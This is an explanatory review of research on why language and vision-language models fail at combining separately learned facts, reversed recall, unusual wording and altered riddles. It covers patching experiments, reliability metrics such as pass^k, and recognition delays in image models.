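# Why language and vision-language models fail when knowledge must be combined, wording is unusual, or a familiar puzzle has been changed

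## The three kinds of failure and how they are tested

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images as well as text and answers in text. Both sometimes fail on questions that most people find easy. In many documented cases, the question presents the relevant knowledge differently from the training data. It may combine pieces of knowledge that appeared separately in that data, use unusual wording, or change a decisive detail of something well known.

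*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of the Perito Moreno glacier and a question about which country it is in. To answer, a model has to combine two steps, recognising the glacier and recalling that it is in Argentina. Most of the VLMs tested recalled fewer such facts from a picture than a language model did from a typed name. Unusual wording can also cause errors. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports the answer "France" to the meaningless question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?". *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tests familiar riddles with a detail changed. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's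 name. In the changed version he leaves on Monday, so the riddle no longer has a trick. Models often looked for a trick in riddles altered this way.

Lack of overall ability is a poor explanation for these failures, because models' ability is so uneven. AI-assisted mathematics now includes computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this progress with models' mistakes on questions such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 similarly describes general-purpose models as excelling in complex settings but failing at simple tasks such as counting objects.

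### How the models work

Training starts with a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words). Given a stretch of this text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. In post-training, developers then refine the model on instructions, worked tasks and people's ratings of its answers.

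This procedure scores the output and ignores how the network arrived at it. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, point out that a model gets the same score for a memorised answer as for one it inferred from two facts. The score is also the same if the model relied on a shortcut, which is a feature that usually goes with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it, such as a sentence pattern that nearly always appears in questions about countries. Training does not penalise a shortcut until it fails on a training example.

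Signals pass through a network's layers in a fixed order and cannot go back within one pass. Meta's small Llama 3 8B model has 32 of these layers. Balesni and colleagues explain why the order matters with the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?". In a two-hop question like this, one fact yields an intermediate item (John Lennon), and a second fact about that item yields the answer (Yoko Ono). If the network stores the first fact in layer 20 and the second in layer 10, the signal has already passed the layer that stores the second fact by the time the network identifies Lennon.

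Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, can avoid this problem. If the model first writes out that the performer is John Lennon, the name becomes part of the text it reads and is available from the first layer of the next pass. Scores from models that had to answer at once are therefore not comparable with scores from models that could reason first. Fascendini and colleagues, for instance, ran all nine of their models without extended reasoning.

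To handle pictures, developers add a vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into lists of numbers. Venhoff and colleagues distinguish three designs:

- In an adapter model, a small connecting network converts the encoder's output into a form that an existing language model can take in alongside words.
- In a cross-attention model, extra components inside the language model consult the encoder's output.
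- In a native model, developers train on images and text together from the beginning.

In the first two designs, the language model learns most of its facts from text before it receives any pictures, so it may recall a fact about a glacier easily from the glacier's name but only with difficulty from a photograph.

Claims about what happens in which layer rest largely on activation patching, which copies internal signals from one run of a model into another to test whether they cause an answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the steps. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal signals, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing the signals at one place in the network with the saved ones. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the signals at that place carry information about the landmark.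 The researcher then repeats the test at other places in the network.

Copying signals from a run that works into a run that fails shows which signals are sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying in the other direction shows which signals are necessary for it. When an answer depends on two components at once, restoring only one does not fix the failing run, but corrupting either one breaks the working run. A researcher who copies in only one direction can therefore miss part of the mechanism. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts, and its results hold only for the kind of prompt tested.

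### Three meanings of "domain"

Much of this research uses the word "domain", but in three different senses. In *XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a domain is an academic field, and the test covers 20 scientific fields and combines up to four of them in one session. In work on images and sound, the word can mean the kind of input, which specialists more often call a modality. Shaib and colleagues use it to mean the subject area of a prompt, such as geography or cuisine, but in their controlled experiment a domain is a single type of fact, such as a person's place of birth.

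"Cross-domain" describes quite different tests. In *XDomainBench*, a cross-domain problem draws on several fields, and a low score may mean that the model could not combine them. In the experiment by Shaib and colleagues, a cross-domain prompt asks for a fact from one subject area in a sentence pattern that the model has learned to associate with another. This does not require combining fields, and a low score suggests that the model was relying on the pattern. Cross-domain integration, which means answering one question with knowledge from different fields, documents or kinds of input, belongs with the first two senses.

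A related term, compositional generalisation, means the ability to handle new combinations of parts learned separately. It covers sentences as well as facts.

### What a wrong answer can mean

In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) define a reasoning failure as any response that departs markedly from expected logic, relevance or factual correctness. They classify these failures by type of reasoning and type of failure. The reasoning can be informal (everyday judgement), formal (logic, mathematics, code) or embodied (dealing with the physical world, including pictures of it). The three types of failure are fundamental failures, which stem from the design or training of the models and show up across many tasks; application-specific limitations, which belong to one area of use; and robustness problems, which appear when a small variation in the question changes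 the result.

In this scheme, failing to join two known facts is a fundamental failure of formal reasoning, and sensitivity to wording is a robustness problem. Missing what is wrong with a picture falls under embodied reasoning as both a limitation and a robustness problem, so the categories overlap. They describe how a failure looks from outside, and Song and colleagues say that the causes of several failures, including the failure to join facts, have not been fully analysed.

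A single wrong answer does not reveal its cause. Suppose a VLM sees the photograph of Perito Moreno and names the wrong country. There are at least five possible explanations:

- Missing knowledge: the model never learned where the glacier is.
- Misperception: it took the glacier for a different one.
- Failure to combine: it can name the glacier from the picture, and can give the country when someone types the name, but cannot do both in one go.
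- A shortcut: pictures of ice in its training data mostly came with the name of some other country, and it gave that name.
- A faulty question: the glacier in the picture crosses a border, or the answer key is wrong.

The remedies differ. More facts in training would help with the first and do little for the third.

Right answers can also be ambiguous, because a model may have read the answer to a two-hop question in its training text and not had to combine anything. To rule this out, Balesni and colleagues trained models on invented people and places, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, so no document on the internet could have stated where Russ's wife was born. They also warn that facts added late and artificially may behave differently from facts learned in ordinary training, so the experiment itself may cause a model's failure to combine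 them.

The standard way to detect a failure to combine knowledge is to test each part separately. Researchers count a fact as known if the model answers a direct question about it correctly. Balesni and colleagues ask who Russ is married to (Hay) and where Hay was born before asking in which city Russ's spouse was born. Answering both parts correctly but failing the joint question is called the compositionality gap, a term that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits to Press and colleagues (2023). Tests that span academic fields have often lacked such a check. Gong and colleagues criticize earlier ones for making it hard to tell whether a model lacks knowledge of a field or can't reason across fields.

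Tests that use images must also check whether the model recognizes what is shown. Venhoff and colleagues first ask the VLM to identify the subject of the image and discard the item if the VLM gets it wrong. They then compare the VLM's answer to the factual question with the answer of a text-only model that is given the subject's name. Because discarding items could leave an unrepresentative set, they also check the rejected images for signs of bias.

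*MOSAIC* (2026), a test of memory in conversational assistants, makes the task easier step by step to show at which stage accuracy is lost, which a single overall score would hide. On questions where newer information replaces older, accuracy was 0.898 when the system received the relevant facts in symbolic form and 0.668 when it had to extract them from the original material. On questions that link two facts, the larger loss came when the system also had to find the right material itself, which lowered accuracy from 0.790 to 0.507.

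To detect shortcuts, researchers use matched pairs, two versions of a question that differ in one detail that changes the right answer. Fascendini and colleagues made 30 pairs by changing a few words in well-known riddles while keeping the structure and length, so that topic and phrasing cannot explain a difference in scores. A model that lacks the knowledge should do badly on both versions, whereas a model that follows a shortcut should get the familiar version right and give the familiar answer, or the familiar kind of answer, to the altered one. Song and colleagues also describe logic-preserving rewordings, such as changing the names in a story problem, but in these the right answer should stay the same.

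However, editing a question can leave it with more than one valid answer. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but while scoring they found that some altered riddles also had a valid inventive answer and some originals also had a valid literal one. They counted these alternatives as correct in their main results, and the pattern also held when they accepted only the planned answers.

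Testing people on the same questions also helps, because an altered question that people fail too may be hard or unclear. The 100 adults in the same study did better on the altered riddles than on the originals, while the models did worse, so the altered wording is unlikely to explain the models' errors. The comparison on the originals is less even, because the researchers excluded responses from people who already knew a riddle, while most of the riddles were probably in the models' training data.

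### One try, any try, every try

A model can answer the same question differently each time because it normally picks each token partly at random. Researchers therefore repeat questions and report up to three measures. Pass@1 is the average chance of success on a single try. Pass@k is the chance of succeeding at least once in k tries. Pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced for tasks such as customer service, is the chance of succeeding on all k tries.

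If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly and its tries are independent, its chance of succeeding four times in a row is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Its chance of at least one success in four tries is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%. Researchers estimate these figures from n recorded tries, c of them successful. To estimate pass^k, the chance that all k tries succeed, they divide the number of ways to choose k tries from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With six successes in eight tries and k = 4, that is 15/70, or 21%.

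The multiplication works for one question at a time. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking tasks, states that the tries must be independent and identically distributed for a given task. An average over many tasks does not meet this condition. A model that always solves nine tasks and never solves a tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^4 is 90% rather than 66%. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% on one try and passed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 tries. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have passed only about 0.03% of them on all 20. It evidently completes some tasks nearly every time and others seldom.

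The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In one configuration of *Bank-World*, with 25 tasks and eight tries at each, a Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once and an Opus model solved 17. But Opus solved six tasks on all eight tries, while Gemini solved none that consistently. Yet *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many publications report only pass@1, too often from a single run.

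Repeating a question also helps narrow down the cause of a mistake. If a model lacks the knowledge or has firmly learned a shortcut, it should fail on nearly every try, so even pass@k stays low. A high pass@k with a much lower pass^k means the model can find the answer, but not reliably. Kelly and colleagues found this second pattern in the strongest models of late 2026. They grouped their 544 easy questions into families of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries and succeeded at least once in every family, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family.

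## Combining two facts learned separately

Answering "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" requires two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The question doesn't mention Texas, so a model that answers without writing out its reasoning has to retrieve Texas from the words about Dallas. It then has to carry that result to the end of the question, where the network produces its answer, and use it there to retrieve Austin.

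The model could also reach "Austin" by a shortcut, because Dallas and Austin often appear together in text. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) screened their two-hop questions for such shortcuts by leaving parts out. They discarded a question for any model that still answered "Yoko Ono" when "the performer of" was removed, leaving only "The spouse of Imagine is". Balesni and colleagues cite work by Lindsey and others (2025), who traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found both real two-hop circuits and shortcut circuits.

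### Facts about invented people

Balesni and colleagues first circulated their paper as *The Two-Hop Curse*. Its central experiment is the one with Russ, his wife Hay and her birthplace, Showing. The researchers made 693 such chains of person, spouse and city. For 450 of them, the training data contained the separate facts and the two-hop question with its answer, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts, each in 30 phrasings. The researchers then tested the models on the two-hop questions about these 243 chains.

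All four models (Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) learned the separate facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could reason in writing. When they had to answer at once, their accuracy was no better than chance. For the Llama and Qwen models, the researchers could also measure the probability the model gave the correct city, which was about the same as for a city taken at random from another question.

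Llama 3 8B did better when both facts in a chain had appeared in the same training document. It then answered some of the two-hop questions without written reasoning, though unrelated text between the facts could lower its accuracy. The model may not have been combining the facts, because a document that mentions Russ, then Hay, then Showing also trains it to predict Showing some way after Russ.

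Llama also had some success without any training on the invented facts when the researchers put the relevant pair in the prompt among ten irrelevant chains, so it could read both facts instead of recalling them. But models can fail even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question that requires following one of those links. Guessing would score 33.3%, and no model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a trillion tokens of training reliably did better. Llama 3 8B is about as large but was trained on far more text, which may explain the different results.

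The most informative variant paired a new fact with a familiar one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language or when it was released, without naming Scala. Across 17 sets of facts, the model answered roughly 20% of these two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning, although it recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and correctly answered about 65% of direct questions about the real things, such as Scala.

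Because the person is fictional, the model must have combined the facts. But if combining them had caused no extra errors, it would have scored close to 65%. Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can combine two separately learned facts as long as one of them comes from ordinary training. Their experiment supports this only for cases where the familiar fact comes second, because they tested no other order.

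### Why the second lookup fails

Because a model's layers run in a fixed order, it may identify the intermediate item too late to look up the second fact. Biran and colleagues tested this on six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with about 7 to 70 billion parameters, using questions built from the public database Wikidata. For each model, they compared questions it answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it could recall each fact on its own.

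Researchers used a form of patching called Patchscopes to find out what a signal represented. They copied the signal from one place in the network into a different prompt, a list of names with short descriptions, and let the model continue the list. If the model went on to describe John Lennon, the signal had represented him. At the last word of phrases such as "the performer of Imagine", they could identify the intermediate item in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it answered the question correctly. In Llama 3 8B, when the model answered correctly, the intermediate item first appeared there around layer 9 of 32 on average. The final answer appeared at the last word of the question, around layer 13 or 14.

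The models often found the intermediate item even on questions they failed, so much of the trouble comes after that step. The evidence that they find it too late is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the item appeared about three layers later in failed questions than in successful ones. In Llama 2 7B the difference was only 0.2 layers, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the item appeared slightly earlier in failed questions.

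A second experiment gives the explanation better support. Biran and colleagues took the signal from a later layer, ran the same question again and inserted the signal at an earlier layer, so that it passed a second time through layers that might hold the missing fact. This method, called back-patching, produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position in the question. These figures are generous, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers for each question and counted a success if any pair worked. Like pass@k, the measure shows that the model could produce the right answer, but it doesn't provide a fix, because nobody knows in advance which pair to use. Biran and colleagues expect written reasoning to work far better in practice.

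Balesni and colleagues raise a strong objection to late lookup as the full explanation. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by chance, and a model should get about half of the two-hop questions right. Theirs got almost none right. They also tried to impose the right order on Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but accuracy stayed at chance. In another attempt, they trained the network to represent the spouse at layer 10 whenever a question referred to someone's spouse. It learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones.

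They suspect a format mismatch instead. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce a signal that makes "Hay" the next word. When it learns where Hay was born, it starts from the word "Hay" as input. The signal that produces "Hay" may be useless for recalling Hay's birthplace. Written reasoning avoids this mismatch too, because the model writes the name and then reads it as input.

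### What the training data must contain

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* supports this suspicion in a much simpler setting. The researchers trained an 8-layer network from scratch on 40,000 facts about meaningless symbols. They built two-hop training questions from 95% of the facts and showed the other 5% only on their own. After long training, the network could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact came from the 95%, even when the first fact had only appeared alone. If the second fact had only appeared alone, accuracy stayed near chance however long they trained the network.

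They trace the failure to how the network's layers divide the work. For a question about a single fact, the lower layers retrieve the answer and the upper layers convert it into an output. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to retrieve a fact too, which they have never learned to do for facts that have only appeared alone. As a check, they used a simple linear formula to predict the network's final signal from its signal at layer 5. This worked almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still had to retrieve a fact.

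The result fits what happened with the invented people. Llama could combine a new first fact with a familiar second fact, such as who created Scala, which had presumably appeared in many contexts in its training text. It failed when the second fact was also new. By the same reasoning, Llama should also fail to combine a familiar first fact with a new second one, but Balesni and colleagues did not test this.

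A remedy based on this diagnosis was to send the signal through the same four layers twice, so that the second lookup used the layers that had learned the facts. With this looped network, accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact had appeared alone and to 84% when both had. With Wikidata facts written in ordinary language, the figures were 79% and 66%, respectively.

Changing the training data helps less. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 networks from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had a birthday, an employer and other attributes, as well as a closest friend and an enemy. The networks correctly answered up to 97% of questions about single facts, but only about 1% of questions such as when someone's closest friend was born. Increasing the networks' size from 124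 million to 774 million parameters made no difference.

For part of this population, Karmim and colleagues then added training data that joined two facts. Data that left out the friend's name raised two-hop accuracy to between 54% and 71%, and the best mixture of formats reached 76%. Data that always included the name left accuracy at 2%, perhaps because the test questions leave it out. For people who had never appeared in such combined data, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% under all nine training conditions. The networks apparently learned associations about particular people, not a general method for joining facts. However, the networks were very small and trained on artificial biographies, and Karmim and colleagues leave open whether ordinary text, where related facts often appear close together, provides the needed exposure to combined facts by itself.

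### The reversal curse

Models can also fail to recall a single fact in the reverse of the order they learned it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on statements about fictitious celebrities, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. The largest version gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked who composed the work, but gave the right description 0.1% of the time when asked who Uriah Hawthorne is. For other celebrities, the training statements put the name first. The model then recalled the description from the name in 50% of cases but never the name from the description, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

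Berglund and colleagues saw a similar imbalance with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time. Given the parents it had named, it could identify the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. They are more cautious about this result because they could not see GPT-4's training data, and its developers may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. The problem was also one of recall, since models could easily reverse a statement when it was in the prompt.

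Next-token training offers an explanation. When a sentence begins with a description and ends with a name, a model learns from it to predict the name from the description, but isn't trained to predict the description from the name. Other training methods reduce the problem considerably. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks in a text, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the order reversed but names kept intact. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversal tasks than conventionally trained ones.

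The reversal curse therefore results from how developers usually train language models, and they can avoid it by training them differently. The percentages for GPT-3 and GPT-4 are for models that are now several generations old, so they don't indicate how often a 2026 model fails on reversed questions. This is particularly true of questions about well-known people, because facts about them appear online in both directions.

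### How many hops recent models manage

Newer models combine familiar facts much better than the early results suggested, but their success depends heavily on the kind of fact. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training text. When the item linking the two facts was a country, the best models combined the facts in 80% of cases. When it was a year, as in which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, they did so in 5%.

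Longer chains of real facts show the differences between model generations more clearly. In one type of two-hop question, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which a famous person died, a pairing that hardly any text would contain. When models answered a set of such questions without written reasoning, GPT-4 got 9.7% right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. With three hops, Opus 4 fell to 7% and Gemini 3 Pro to 34%, and with four hops every model was at or near chance. The Gemini figures are somewhat less certain because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning, so the test had to suppress it indirectly.

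The two-hop scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro are higher because the numbers from 1 to 300 were added after the question as filler. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4 scored 17%. The filler gives the network more positions at which to compute before it answers, although it contains no intermediate results and adds no layers. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect. Opus 4's score also rose from 31% to 52% on a subset of better-known facts.

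OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went further in September 2026. Subramani wrote 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, checking that neither used any reasoning tokens. In one series of questions, the answer is the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one a city's airport is named after, and the versions differ in how they identify the city.

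| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

With 50 tries at each, the difference between 70% and 62% could be chance, but the fall across the whole series is large. Every version has the same answer, and each description adds a fact that few people would call obscure. Subramani roughly estimates that Astra can handle four or five hops, and Sol two or three, when at least one of the facts is fairly rare. The test is small and informal, and he warns that his count of the hops may be off by one. However, he made up many of the questions himself, so Astra is unlikely to have seen those in training.

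A broader measure shows a similar trend. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* introduced 43 benchmarks that test models when they must answer without reasoning first. It measures their ability as a time horizon, which is how long a human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to a forecast based on models up to April 2026, this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes, with marked gains on multi-hop lookup. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the benchmarks.

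Subramani thinks looping may explain the jump. A looped network gets several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers, which is what back-patching did artificially and what repaired the small 8-layer networks. He says OpenAI denies this and attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, which he finds too vague to explain so many more hidden steps. Raschka, who writes about model design, treats the reports about Astra's architecture as rumours. If they are true, a change of design can largely remove the weakness that the small experiments identified. Otherwise, conventional networks can do much more than those experiments suggested.

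Claude Opus 4.5 shows the failure most clearly, because the test of real facts checked both whether it knew each fact and whether it could combine them in writing. It answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the multi-hop questions when it could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, it did worse than Opus 4, which answered 31% of two-hop questions correctly. Neither missing knowledge nor confusing questions can explain a gap that large. Without written reasoning, the model usually could not use the first fact to find the second before it had to answer.

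## Recognising something in a picture and recalling facts about it

A question about a picture can also take two steps. A model shown a photograph of the Perito Moreno glacier and asked which country it is in must first recognise the glacier and then recall the country, just as a two-hop question about "the performer of Imagine" requires it to identify the performer first. A text-only model that is given the glacier's name only has to recall the country.

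### Fourteen models compared

Venhoff and colleagues measured how having to recognise a subject in a picture affects a VLM's recall of facts about it. They took pictures from Wikipedia and had GPT-4.1 write 15,000 factual questions that did not name the subject. Each VLM answered questions from this pool until it had answered 1,000 about subjects it had identified correctly. The researchers then put the same questions, with the subject's name, to the text-only model the VLM was built on. Native models such as GPT-4o have no separate text-only version, so the researchers compared the same model's answers when it was given a picture and when it was given a typed name.

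Eleven of the 14 VLMs recalled less from the picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of them, when they had to answer at once and when they could reason in writing.

| VLM | Name, at once | Picture, at once | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B (adapter) | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (adapter) | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
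| Pixtral-Large-124B (adapter) | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (adapter) | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
| Gemma-3-12B (native) | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o (native) | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

The LLaVA models, which had comparatively little training on images, lost the most points. Pixtral-Large lost 12 points despite having 124 billion parameters. Native models lost four points at most.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B did better when given the picture than its text-only version did when given the name. This may be because training on images also changes the language model inside a VLM, rather than because a picture is a better cue. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that Qwen VLMs beat their text-only counterparts even at finding facts in long texts without pictures. Giving the VLM the typed name would have been a fairer test.

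Venhoff and colleagues checked that each model recognised the subject, but not that it knew the fact. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, checked both. They kept a question only if the VLM could identify the picture and answer correctly when given both the picture and the name. They also removed questions that a model could answer from a picture of random pixels, since these needed no recognition. On the remaining questions, seven models of the GPT-4V generation averaged 84.7% accuracy when given the name and 42% when given the picture. The drop was largest in simple arithmetic. When a picture of a handwritten digit replaced the typed digit in sums such as 5 + 17, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 31.3%, although the models had identified all of those digits correctly.

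### How recognition can come too late

When a language model reads "Perito Moreno Glacier", its early layers add stored facts about the glacier to the signals at those words. The parts of a layer that do this, called MLPs, process each position in the text separately. Middle and late layers then carry the requested fact to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

In a LLaVA model, the photograph enters as several hundred signals that are very different from the signals for words. According to Venhoff and colleagues, the network identifies Perito Moreno only in its middle or late layers, after the signals have passed the early MLPs that hold the facts. Biran and colleagues proposed the same late lookup for text-only models, but here a picture supplies the intermediate item.

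They support this account with attribution scores, which estimate how much each part of each layer contributes to a correct answer. They added random noise to the name or the picture and calculated how much the change in each part contributed to the change in the output. In the text-only models, the early layers at the name and the middle to late layers at the end of the prompt both mattered. In three LLaVA models, only the middle to late layers did. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lose little or no accuracy with pictures, both sets of layers mattered.

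They also trained probes, simple classifiers that use a network's signals at a single layer, to identify which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply in the middle to late ones. In Gemma and Qwen, they did well at every layer.

Venhoff and colleagues used patching as a causal test. For each LLaVA model, they took 100 questions that it had got wrong and its text-only version had got right. They copied the outputs of the early MLPs from the text-only run, where the name was present, into the run with the picture. On average this recovered 35% of the lost answers. Copying the same outputs to a randomly chosen position recovered 16%, and back-patching the VLM's own signals recovered 13%.

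About two thirds of the failures remained. The method may partly explain this. A picture has no position that corresponds to the words of a name, so the researchers had to estimate where to insert the signals, and training on images had altered the language model into which they were inserted. However, 35% was the best result among several ranges of layers.

A more serious difficulty is that the copied outputs already contain facts about the glacier. The experiment therefore shows that the VLM was missing those facts at that point, but not that late recognition was the reason. Back-patching tests timing more directly, and it did no better than copying to a random place. Late recognition is probably part of the explanation for the LLaVA models, but the patching results do not show that it is most of it.

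Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, had earlier found drops of 4 to 18 points and explained them differently. They swapped the image signals of two pictures partway through a run. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, the swap changed which subject the model named until about layer 20, so up to that point the model was still taking the subject's identity from the picture. They suggest that too few layers then remain to find the fact. This fits well with a common mistake, in which models asked for the spouse of the person in a photograph named the person in the photograph. If this explanation is right, a deeper network should do better, whereas if Venhoff and colleagues are right, extra layers at the end would help only if they also stored the facts. A LLaVA model with 34 billion parameters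 did lose less than the one with 7 billion (12 points against 18), but the two differed in more than depth.

Recognition may also not be slow. *LatentLens* (2026) found that image signals are interpretable as soon as they enter the language model, and that they already resemble the signals words produce around layers 8 to 16. If so, image signals enter in a form that suits the middle layers, and the early layers may be unable to use them. Venhoff and colleagues had found almost no similarity between image signals and the signals for isolated words before any layer had processed them. The two findings can both be true because the similarity in *LatentLens* is to words that several layers have already processed.

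Even the models that seemed to recognise pictures early show signs of delay in a different test. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, put a false statement in the prompt, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked about the tower by name or with a picture. Gemma-3-12B gave the country it had learned in training for 2% of named buildings and 83% of pictured ones. The model could recall the stored fact from the picture, but it failed to connect the picture with the false statement in the prompt. Paraselli and colleagues found that when a building is named, early layers normally make this connection and hold back the stored fact. Back-patching the image signals moved the answers for pictures closer to those for names.

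They conclude that these models, too, recognise what a picture shows late in processing, which is hard to reconcile with the probe results. But a probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it, and telling 50 kinds of object apart is easier than recognising a particular building.

### Written reasoning and more training on images

A VLM that writes "Perito Moreno Glacier" before it answers can then process the name like any other text. Venhoff and colleagues tested this by prompting models to describe the picture and identify its subject before answering. Pixtral-Large rose from 56% to 71%, one point short of its text-only version under the same conditions. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash closed their gaps completely, and LLaVA-1.5-13B halved its gap. The smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point, partly because its answers became less orderly when it reasoned. Gemma-3-12B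 had no gap to close and still gained six points, so some of the improvement has nothing to do with late recognition.

Written reasoning did not help in the same way when the prompt contained false statements. Paraselli and colleagues found that the difference between pictures and names remained at 27 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 31 in Ministral-3-8B, though it shrank to 16 in Gemma-3-12B.

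The other remedy is more training on pictures. Qwen2.5-VL has the same basic design as LLaVA, but its developers trained it on more than 4 trillion tokens of combined image and text data. Venhoff and colleagues think this much training is why both it and native models recall facts from pictures so well. This is a reasonable guess, but the models differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not vary the amount of training while keeping the rest fixed.

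*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a controlled experiment on the amount of training text. The researchers trained models from scratch on 50 billion tokens of visual data plus between zero and 200 billion tokens of language. More language improved the models' understanding of images throughout this range, with especially large relative gains on questions that require knowledge. Much of a VLM's knowledge about pictures evidently comes from text.

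### Models released in 2026

Current models that reason before answering make most of their errors in recognising the subject of a picture. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, tested Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B on 1,257 questions about the subjects of pictures. On average, 76.3% of the errors came from mistaking the subject for something else, a type of case that Venhoff and colleagues discarded. When the researchers replaced the picture with the subject's name, the models correctly answered 84.9% of the questions where they had misidentified the subject. Typing the name would therefore remove roughly two thirds of all errors. At most about a quarter of the errors could be failures to recall a fact about a subject the model had recognised, and some of those must occur because the model doesn't know the fact.

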